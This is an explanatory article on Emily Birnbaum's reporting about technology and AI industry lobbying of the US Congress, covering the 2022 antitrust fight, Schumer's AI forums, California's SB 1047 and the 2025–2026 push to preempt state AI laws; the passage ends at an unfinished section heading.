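# Emily Birnbaum's reporting on AI lobbying and Congress

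## Emily Birnbaum's career and methods as a lobbying reporter

Emily Birnbaum reports for Bloomberg News on how technology companies and their investors try to influence the US Congress. Her main subject is now artificial intelligence, and her recent work includes a June 2025 article on the industry's push against state AI laws and a February 2026 investigation of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Before that, she spent much of her time covering the debate over whether Congress should curb the market power of Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

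Birnbaum began as a technology policy reporter at The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, and then spent about a year at Protocol, a technology news site. Politico hired her to cover tech lobbying starting April 5, 2021, as Roush reported in *Politico hires Protocol's Birnbaum* (2021). She wrote on Twitter that she wanted to "laser-focus" on how some of the world's largest companies "are trying to get their way in Washington." She started covering the same beat at Bloomberg on July 11, 2022, according to Roush's *Bloomberg hires Birnbaum to cover tech lobbying and influence* (2022).

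She was still at Bloomberg in 2026, when she co-wrote a long article on AI money in that year's midterm elections. Her beat has widened over time. Her Bloomberg Government author page lists stories from October 2025 on the government shutdown, health insurers' lobbying, and the crypto and tech donors behind President Trump's White House ballroom. She often writes with colleagues, as she did for six of the ten Bloomberg articles on Fortune's *Emily Birnbaum* page, which date from 2022 to 2025.

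### How companies influence Congress, and the traces they leave

Most lobbying happens in conversation. A lobbyist employed by a company or an outside firm meets a member of Congress, or more often an aide who drafts bills, and argues for or against a change. Federal law requires the company or firm to file a quarterly report, called a lobbying disclosure, on what it spent and which issues it lobbied on. Reporters can search these filings, add them up and compare companies, but the filings have gaps. Each gives total spending for the quarter without breaking it down by issue. It lists the chamber or agency that the lobbyists contacted but not the individual senator, and the company doesn't have to say whether it supported or opposed a bill.

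Companies also work through trade associations, which they fund to argue for their shared interests, often so that no single company has to do so in public. An association reports its own lobbying but need not name its funders. Companies use sympathetic think tanks and advocacy groups in a similar but looser way. According to Axios (2021), a company shares its talking points with a like-minded group, someone there writes an op-ed or blog post, and the company's lobbyists show the article to lawmakers as evidence of support. Lawmakers can't easily tell how independent the author was.

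Lobbyists also give to candidates' campaigns and "bundle" donations, which means collecting checks from other people and delivering them together. Larger sums go to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a named donor may itself be a "dark money" group, which spends on elections without revealing where its money came from. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) dates the growth of both kinds of group to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The center, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, treats election spending and lobbying as one continuous effort in which donors help decide who can mount a viable campaign and lobbyists then press whoever won.

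People also move between Congress and lobbying, a pattern known as the revolving door. A former aide brings an employer knowledge of how a committee works and friendships with people who still work there. Lobbyists also go to work for Congress. In January 2021, The Intercept (2021) reported that the newly elected Congress was hiring a wave of corporate lobbyists as senior staff, including a new chief of staff for Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska who had represented mining interests in the state. These moves are fairly easy to trace because people announce new jobs and lobbyists must list their past government posts when they register.

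### Congressional aides who left for technology companies

In the fall of 2021, Birnbaum and John Hendel reported for Politico on the revolving door, examining where Congress's technology specialists were going as both chambers prepared to regulate the industry. AllSides, a website that sorts news by political leaning, posted the article on October 12, 2021, under its original headline, *Big tech sweeps up Hill staffers* (AllSides, 2021). Politico reviewed recent departures and found that more than a dozen senior Democratic aides on technology and telecom policy had left that year, many of them for lobbying jobs at companies such as Facebook, Apple, Verizon and Charter Communications or at the National Association of Broadcasters.

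John Branscome, who had been the senior Democratic technology staffer on the Senate Commerce Committee, left in September for Facebook's federal policy team, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that summarized the Politico article. On October 5 the same committee heard testimony from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, complained at that hearing of "lobbyists around every single corner of this building." Another aide, Lara Muldoon, had left the office of the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, in June for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

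This is about as solid as reporting on influence gets, because each departure has a name, a date and a new employer that anyone can check. But a dozen exits in a year don't show a rise without a comparison to other years, and low pay could also explain them without any strategy by the companies. Burgat (2021), in *The Technology 202*, first published in The Washington Post two months earlier, put the gap between congressional and private-sector pay at as much as 145 percent and argued that a raise could help even the odds. Underpaid experts will leave whether or not a bill is pending. Congress still loses their knowledge to the companies, but that is a weaker charge than saying firms were stripping a committee of its staff ahead of a fight.

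### Apple's money and the App Association

At Bloomberg, Birnbaum asked whose interests the App Association, a trade group also known as ACT, served in *Apple Flexes Muscle as Quiet Power Behind App Group* (Bloomberg Law, September 19, 2022). ACT presents itself as the voice of thousands of app developers, but its budget came largely from Apple. Many developers object to the 15 to 30 percent cut Apple takes on paid apps and subscriptions in its App Store, yet ACT opposed the Open App Markets Act, a bill that would have let developers avoid that cut.

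Birnbaum's sources included four former ACT employees, who spoke anonymously about internal matters, and people who had attended the group's annual "fly-ins," at which developers come to Washington to meet lawmakers. She also used public financial filings and interviewed ACT's leaders, its members and a rival. ACT confirmed to her that more than half of its funding came from Apple (Bloomberg, 2022), and the filings showed just over $9 million in contributions from all donors in 2020. If Apple's share was the same that year, it gave at least $4.5 million. Apple was not a member of ACT. ACT's executive director, Chelsea Thomas, was a former Apple lobbyist, and fly-in attendees told Birnbaum that before the meetings with lawmakers, ACT often handed out talking points that mirrored Apple's agenda.

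Apple declined to comment. ACT's president, Morgan Reed, told Birnbaum that the idea of his group fronting for Apple "doesn't pass the laugh test." He and other executives said they set policy according to their members' preferences, and that they consider Apple's positions but don't take orders from the company. One member, the software developer Thomas Gorczynski, asked why it would be unreasonable for a major donor to hold the same position as the small contributors.

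The report makes two claims about Apple's share of the organization's funding, and one is better supported than the other. The organization itself admitted, against its own interest, that Apple provides "more than half", and nobody has reason to doubt that. The opening paragraph's claim that Apple provides "the vast majority" rests on former employees, who told Birnbaum that the true share was much higher than half. They were in a position to know, but they may also have had grievances, which readers cannot judge without knowing their names. Anonymity lets people describe how decisions are made without losing a job or a friend, but the public then has to rely on the reporter's judgment of them. Birnbaum's best protection was to get part of their story confirmed on the record.

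Whether Apple controls ACT is even less clear. A group can agree with its largest funder because the funder pays it, or a company can fund a group because the two already agree, and the budget would look the same either way. The former employees' description of Apple shaping policy positions from behind the scenes supports the first explanation, as do the borrowed talking points. Gorczynski's remark is a fair statement of the second. Rick VanMeter, who led a rival developers' group called the Coalition for App Fairness, gave Birnbaum some evidence of ACT's effect on Congress. He said that when he received ACT's materials as a congressional aide, he had assumed the group was "the unified voice of app developers." He was not neutral, since his coalition's members included Epic Games, which was in court against Apple, and Spotify, another Apple opponent. In April 2025 Birnbaum reported, in an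 article that Fortune republished, that Meta and several app makers had launched their own Washington lobbying group to fight Apple and Google.

### The defeat of the antitrust bills

Birnbaum based *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) on 45 interviews with lawmakers, aides, lobbyists, experts and advocates. The article describes the failure of two bills that the large technology companies treated as threats to their existence, the Open App Markets Act and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. The second would have stopped the companies from using their platforms to put competitors at a disadvantage. Both bills had sponsors from each party and cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, by 20 votes to 2 and 16 to 6 respectively, but neither reached the Senate floor. The article came out on December 20, the day after congressional leaders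 left both bills out of the year's final spending package.

The companies and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years, plus $130 million on advertising, mostly in swing states. They gave more than $5 million to politicians, and tech lobbyists bundled over $1 million for the committee defending the Democrats' majority. Smaller tech companies and consumer groups on the other side spent $2 million on ads. The advertising figure comes from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads, because lobbying disclosures mostly don't cover commercials aimed at the public.

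The $100 million is best read as the industry's total lobbying spending in Washington during a period when these bills were its main concern. Lobbying disclosures don't show how much a company spent on a single bill. Amazon's quarterly total, for example, also covers its lobbying on taxes, labor rules and government contracts. The disclosures therefore can't support the headline Fortune gave an article that Anna Edgerton and Birnbaum had written about the same campaign three months earlier, which said Big Tech had spent $95 million "trying to kill" one bill.

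Birnbaum relied on her interviews to establish the course of events. The chief executives of Apple and Google, Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai, met with members of the Judiciary Committee. From February 2022, several Democratic senators proposed changes on privacy and cybersecurity, many of which the companies had raised first. In the spring, a group of internet law scholars, some of whom had received Google funding, warned that the antitrust bill could hamper the removal of misinformation and hate speech. Four Democrats then pressed Klobuchar, the bill's lead sponsor, to amend it, but she would lose Republican support if she changed the language on speech and Democratic support if she didn't. Meanwhile, two senators from states where the ads were running, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Mark Kelly of Arizona, urged their leaders to delay a vote until after the elections.

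Klobuchar's office told Birnbaum that it had made more than 150 changes to the legislation. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, agreed that the lobbying had been "very forceful" but said he shared some of the companies' concerns, including about competition with China. None of the four companies comments in the version the Los Angeles Times printed, though their arguments appear throughout. Edgerton and Birnbaum had set out those arguments in September, reporting the industry's view that the bill would weaken privacy, threaten national security and make popular products worse (Fortune, 2022).

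Birnbaum called the bills "the victim of an epic lobbying campaign," but she also attributed their failure to partisan gridlock, personal animosity among lawmakers, bigger priorities, inaction by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and a perception that Klobuchar would not compromise. The requests for delay from Hassan and Kelly are the best evidence that the money mattered, because they connect spending on ads to a specific act. Still, a senator facing a close election might have wanted to avoid a divisive vote even without the ads. The dispute over speech is more ambiguous. The scholars may have believed what they wrote, and the two parties did want opposite things from the bill, so lobbyists may only have exploited an existing disagreement.

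No vote took place, so the count remains in dispute. Schumer maintained that the bills lacked the necessary 60 votes, while the sponsors insisted they had them. Senator Charles Grassley, the lead Republican sponsor, had counted 20 votes in his party. If all 20 had held, the sponsors would have needed only 40 of the 50 senators in the Democratic caucus, and four wavering Democrats could not have blocked the bill alone. But Republicans were withdrawing their support too. One of them, John Kennedy of Louisiana, blamed Klobuchar's manner and told Birnbaum that senators do not respond to force-feeding.

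Forty-five interviews do not remove this difficulty, because nearly everyone with inside knowledge of a defeat has a stake in how others explain it. Advocates would rather blame money than their own tactics, and a senator who changed sides is unlikely to credit a television ad. The interviews can establish who met whom, in what order the objections arrived and which of them started with the companies, and having many witnesses with different interests helps guard against error on those points. But they cannot show what would have happened in 2022 without the lobbyists. The same spending package did include three narrower antitrust bills, including more money for the agencies that enforce competition law, so the companies' campaign had not deterred Congress from antitrust legislation altogether.

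## Schumer's AI forums, California's SB 1047 and effective altruist funding, 2023 to 2024

The antitrust bills died in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By May 2023, the head of OpenAI was urging senators to regulate AI. Over the next year and a half, people in Washington and Sacramento argued about whether senators should take advice from technology executives in private, whether a grantmaker worried about AI catastrophes should pay for congressional staff, and whether California should regulate the largest AI models before Congress did.

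Birnbaum does not appear to have written about any of these subjects. At Bloomberg, Oma Seddiq covered the first of Schumer's private AI forums and Shirin Ghaffary covered SB 1047. Brendan Bordelon of Politico investigated funding from an effective altruist grantmaker.

### Nine closed meetings

Congress held nine hearings on AI between May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the first, and early August. Those hearings and three Senate briefings featured almost 50 speakers, as Seddiq and Elizabeth Kim reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023). But Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, considered the "traditional approach of committee hearings" inadequate, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). He and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans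 Mike Rounds and Todd Young, instead hosted nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6.

Rounds said the format would bring out many opinions quickly and let people be frank instead of "grandstanding in front of a camera." Senators at a hearing take turns questioning witnesses in public, but at the first forum Schumer and then Rounds were to ask the participants guided questions over two three-hour sessions. Schumer told Axios that committees would write the legislation, using what they learned from the forums. His model was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking (Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023)).

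The guest list for September 13 had 22 names, mostly from industry, according to Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. It included Elon Musk of Tesla, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella and Bill Gates of Microsoft, and Altman. A smaller group from labor and civil society included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Schumer, the majority leader, told reporters that more than 60 senators attended the morning session (Axios, 2023). He had personally phoned many of the participants to invite them, according to a Bloomberg report that Government Technology reprinted as *Tech Leaders Talk AI During Closed U.S. Senate Meeting*. A year earlier, Pichai and Apple's Tim Cook had been meeting with senators to fight a bill.

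Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the event let the industry "lobby Congress without anybody to push back against them." Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted the executives to testify in open hearings. Axios reported that critics also complained that senators could not question the executives directly.

Some participants did push back, though Warren had said nobody would. Deb Raji, a Berkeley researcher, challenged Musk when he appeared to play down the dangers of self-driving cars, and Zuckerberg, Altman and Gates disagreed about open-source AI. These exchanges are public only because people in the room described them to Bloomberg, and such accounts don't always match. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI and that "every single person raised their hands." *Chuck Schumer says he asked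 Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) took its headline from that remark. Bloomberg's sources said nearly every hand went up, a discrepancy that a transcript would have resolved.

The show of hands committed the executives to little, since any of them could support regulation in general and still oppose every bill that committees were likely to write. Some of the companies had proposed a new federal agency and licenses for the most powerful models, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that licensing would "cement the market power of a few players." Most of the executives wanted rules on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it.

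Senators paid less attention to the later forums, and the mix of guests varied. By Miller's count, unions supplied 13 of the 127 attendees at the first seven. The last forum, on national security, had 21 guests, two of them from civil society groups and one from a union. Most of the technology representatives there asked for more government money to speed up AI for defense and intelligence.

The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios," attracted only two senators besides the hosts. Schumer asked the 17 participants for their "p(doom)," their estimated probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tech Policy Press that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. If he remembered correctly, the pattern is striking, but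 it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because people who think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it or build it. Russell also had a position to defend, since he had signed a public letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

### Open Philanthropy and the fellows in Senate offices

A month after the first forum, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding some of the Senate staff working on AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. By the fall of 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in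 Washington*. Part of its money went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government as fellows.

Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue, according to Fortune's (2023) summary of Bordelon's article. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently announced a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

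Fellows work for a senator while someone else pays their salary, and critics saw a conflict of interest if the funder also had views about the industry that Congress was about to regulate, or friends in it. Bordelon's article also reported the complaint that talk of distant catastrophes diverts Congress from more immediate rules that would constrain technology firms. Blumenthal's office was the most awkward case, because large AI developers had proposed licensing and smaller competitors stood to lose from it. Still, a former OpenAI employee may know a great deal about AI without working in OpenAI's interest. The grantmaker's connection to the industry has since become easier to see. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favorite of executives at the AI company Anthropic and a likely main channel for donations from the new fortunes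 that AI is creating.

Defenders of the fellowships argue that Congress needs the help. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that many of the people who understand AI best already work for the companies with the most at stake in regulation. When congressional offices lack expertise, they rely on briefings sponsored by those companies. Bordelon's series on effective altruist money cited Birnbaum and John Hendel's 2021 Politico article on technology aides leaving Congress. That article never mentions effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, but it documents the shortage that the fellowships are supposed to relieve, so it supports the defense at least as much as the criticism.

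In December 2023 Bordelon reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft, like Open Philanthropy, were funding congressional staff involved in the AI debate. The companies had a more direct interest in the outcome, since Congress was considering rules for their products. If outside funding of staff salaries is a problem, it is a problem in both cases, and the remedy would be for Congress to pay for its own experts.

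The placements are as easy to check as the job moves of 2021, but their effect is harder to establish. A fellow might draft a bill, or might explain a technical term to a senator who had already decided. The dispute has continued. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner stated in a headline that a nonprofit linked to effective altruism had placed fellows in key government offices and "secured influence."

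### The roadmap and the missing law

On May 15, 2024, Schumer's group published a 31-page roadmap with its conclusions from the forums (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). It asked Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. According to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), the roadmap also called for a comprehensive data privacy law, transparency requirements, protection against discriminatory uses of AI, worker training and stronger barriers to foreign adversaries acquiring sensitive technology.

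IBM's Krishna praised the Senate's AI report, but most of the responses collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) were much less friendly. The report is evidence against the fear that Open Philanthropy's fellows had captured the Senate, because its most concrete proposal was a research budget, not the licensing system that Blumenthal wanted.

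The roadmap assigned the drafting of bills to committees, which might pass their work piece by piece, as ABC 17 News' *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI* explained. It came out less than six months before an election. Lawmakers often attach smaller measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual defense authorization, but the law firm Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* predicted that they would keep major AI provisions out for fear of sinking carefully negotiated packages. Republicans won the Senate in November, and Schumer lost control of its schedule.

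In August 2023, Seddiq and Kim reported that groups advising Congress were already worried it would keep studying AI until the elections took priority. That is more or less what happened, and the forums never produced a comprehensive AI bill. Lobbyists therefore had no bill to defeat, unlike opponents of the 2022 antitrust bills, which had text, sponsors and committee votes, so the absence of an AI bill is little evidence of how powerful AI lobbyists are. Companies that preferred no federal rules benefited from the delay, whether or not they helped cause it. As late as June 2026, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* judged that the chances of any AI bill passing that year were shrinking by the day.

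### SB 1047

California came much closer to enacting a law. Senate Bill 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, would have applied to companies building AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to run safety tests (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*) and to build in a "kill switch" in case a system went rogue or someone misused it (Michigan Public, 2024). To prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, it would also have imposed a form of liability on developers (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

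Meta told lawmakers that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California," and Google, Y Combinator and startup founders also sent letters opposing it (The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024)). OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. By late August, OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg. Pluribus News found that a legislative analysis listed more than three opponents for every supporter, though this count of mobilized groups doesn't show how many Californians agreed with them.

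The bill's supporters also had resources. They included Musk, prominent AI researchers and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and Semafor's earlier reporting on the center's funding.

OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for Congress. That view is reasonable, since a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not stop at the state line, and a company that sells one model nationwide would rather follow one set of rules. Wiener answered that he would support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and California had a responsibility to act in the meantime. Wiener had the stronger argument in August 2024. Schumer's forums had ended eight months earlier, the roadmap had handed the work to committees, and no comprehensive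 bill was close to passing. Waiting for Congress therefore meant that large AI developers would have no binding safety rules.

Some members of Congress sided with the companies against SB 1047. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren, jointly opposed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it separately. Lofgren wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it had "very little public safety benefit" and that he should veto it, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

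The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin at the end of August, after amendments that the AI critic Gary Marcus said had "watered down" the original. Newsom had a month to decide, and industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood figures lobbied his office heavily during that time (KQED). He vetoed the bill on September 29, calling it well-intentioned but saying its stringent requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies. He also said it focused too much on the largest models, when smaller and more specialized ones could prove just as disruptive.

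Newsom's first reason for the veto was one the industry had given. His second ran against the industry's interests, because a law that also covered smaller models would have applied to many of the startups that opposed SB 1047 for fear of its effect on them. He may have believed both reasons, or he may have wanted one that sounded less like a favor to large companies. Neither the veto message nor the list of people who lobbied him can settle that. Wiener called the decision a "missed opportunity." An override would have required two-thirds of both houses and would have been unusual in California. In 2025 the industry took a stronger version of OpenAI's argument for federal rules to Congress, asking lawmakers to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

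## The push to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added language to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have kept states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The proposal is usually called the state AI law moratorium. OpenAI, Meta and Google had argued that state rules would hold the technology back, according to Bloomberg Government's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025), and Meta had told the White House in April that such rules would raise AI companies' compliance costs. Congress often overrides state rules, which lawyers call preemption, by writing a national rule to replace them, but the moratorium didn't include one.

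Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq described the campaign for the moratorium in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), published on June 25 as the Senate prepared to vote. They wrote that states had passed dozens of AI laws in the past few years, including laws that restricted deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), protected artists or banned discrimination by algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of preemption, had counted at least 200 laws that the moratorium would have blocked. That count may be so much higher because it included all "automation-related" laws, such as rules for self-driving cars.

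The tax bill appealed to the moratorium's sponsors because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, without any Democrats. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from such bills if they have no real bearing on the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Birnbaum and Seddiq left this out and described both the House and Senate versions as a ban on enforcement. The omission is significant because a state willing to give up the grants could have kept its laws. They did report a further concession by the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, whose latest text let states pass "tech-neutral laws," such as general consumer protection statutes that also cover AI.

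Most companies left the lobbying to trade associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a technology group, so they did not have to ask Congress in their own names to cancel laws against deepfakes or discrimination. Some of the industry's best-known investors and founders publicly supported the ban. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, urged Republicans on X to keep it, and Marc Andreessen shared posts in favor of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also voiced support the same day.

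### One standard or fifty

Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that inconsistent state rules would cause problems. A developer typically sells the same AI model in every state, so if the rules conflict, it must either build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. In the second case, one state's legislature sets policy for the whole country. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security." The Chamber called state and local rules "confusing." Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said a national standard would help smaller companies in particular, presumably because they can't afford lawyers to track fifty sets of rules. David Sacks, the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, called the moratorium the "correct small government position" and wanted light federal rules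 that would help the country win the AI race.

Opponents said the states were protecting people from harms that Congress had done nothing about. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cited her state's recent law against using AI to copy musicians without permission. She and Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed to strip the moratorium from the bill. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said the moratorium would interfere with states' ability to protect their citizens. Officials in all 50 states criticized it, including some Republican attorneys general. Two other Republican senators had milder doubts. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long."

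The opponents had the better argument in this exchange. Humphries and Kratsios gave good reasons for Congress to write one rule in place of fifty, but the bill's moratorium would have blocked the states' rules without replacing them. It would also have weakened the industry's incentive to accept a federal law later, because the fear of strict state laws gives companies a reason to bargain in Washington. Cruz's exception for tech-neutral laws met only part of the objection, because many of the laws in question, including those on deepfakes, deal with AI specifically.

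The argument about small companies is stronger for some laws than for others. A startup that sells hiring software in twenty states would struggle with twenty definitions of algorithmic discrimination. But laws on the safety of the most advanced models, which the largest developers fought hardest, tend to exempt small companies. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have done so through a threshold for training costs.

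### The 99 to 1 vote

On July 1, six days after the article appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the tax bill. Supporters of the moratorium had cut it to five years in a last attempt at compromise, but the deal failed.

Birnbaum and Seddiq had called the industry's success in getting the moratorium into the bill "a stunning demonstration of their ascendant influence in Washington." That now looks too strong, but they were describing the industry's influence over the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress, which the vote didn't disprove. The industry lacked the support of ordinary senators. The article had given readers reason to expect trouble, since it named four Republicans with reservations and reported that the party could lose only three votes. Those four and the 47 members of the Democratic caucus would have been enough to strike the provision.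 Birnbaum and Seddiq also quoted Neil Chilson of the tech-backed Abundance Institute, who thought the moratorium had "a real shot," but they gave the opposition at least as much space.

The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all the Republicans who had supported it must have changed sides by the end. Politicians have little reason to cast a losing vote for a provision that opponents can call a gift to big technology companies. The vote is good evidence that the ban lacked a majority, but much weaker evidence of how many senators would accept another form of preemption. Republican leaders were trying again within five months.

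### The defense bill

Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing for another attempt to block state AI laws, after five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant ones. The spokesman in the article again came from a trade association, the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon.

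On November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in a post on Truth Social and suggested that Congress put it in the must-pass defense bill (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025)). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading the effort and wanted to head off new rules in New York and California. It cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions, but Scalise later confirmed that he had been looking for a way to pass the measure.

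A group of House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers on November 26 to oppose the plan, citing the 99 to 1 vote as a "clear, bipartisan message" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Birnbaum and Maeve Sheehey covered his remarks that day in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) and called the outcome the industry's second defeat of the year. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws.

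The proposals had changed since the summer. Birnbaum and Sheehey reported that some versions would have replaced state laws with a narrow set of federal standards. This answered at least part of the objection that the moratorium put nothing in place of those laws. But lawmakers on the defense committees of both chambers resisted adding AI to their bill, much as the law firm Steptoe had predicted in 2024. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said only that both sides were "kind of dug in." Because nobody voted this time, it is harder to tell whether preemption failed on its merits or because the committees wanted to protect the defense bill.

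### Trump's executive order

On December 11, nine days after Scalise's remarks, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Skylar Woodhouse, Birnbaum and Hadriana Lowenkron described its terms in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The attorney general was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and was to set conditions on states' access to BEAD money. Other departments were to consider whether they could withhold grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with the president's policy. White House advisers were to draft a law to preempt such laws.

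The broadband condition closely resembles the one in the Senate's version of the moratorium, so Trump was trying to do by executive order something that senators had voted down five months earlier.

Birnbaum and Seddiq had predicted in June that the industry's influence would probably shape executive action even if the moratorium failed, and they were right. Woodhouse, Birnbaum and Lowenkron reported that the order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, and that the White House turned to it after failing in Congress. Trump said he had consulted many technology leaders and indicated that Apple's Tim Cook was one of them. This shows that the companies had access and got much of what they wanted, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Sacks, who championed the order, had publicly supported the moratorium since at least June, and the administration, which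 saw AI as a race against China, had its own reasons to dislike state rules.

The order was also weaker than the headlines suggested. A president can't repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law only when Congress has passed a statute or an agency uses powers that a statute gave it, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could still discourage states from acting, even if the administration won no lawsuits. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg that the order was "designed to chill state-level action."

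Most states don't seem to have been very intimidated. *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (Seddiq, 2026) reported that dozens of them were moving ahead with new AI measures when the 90-day deadline arrived in March 2026. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) described states as increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also disagreed with him.

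Colorado best supports Givens's view. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it had not yet taken effect when the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado legislators had already amended the law once, so federal pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

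In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under it, federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

### From the White House framework to a federal floor

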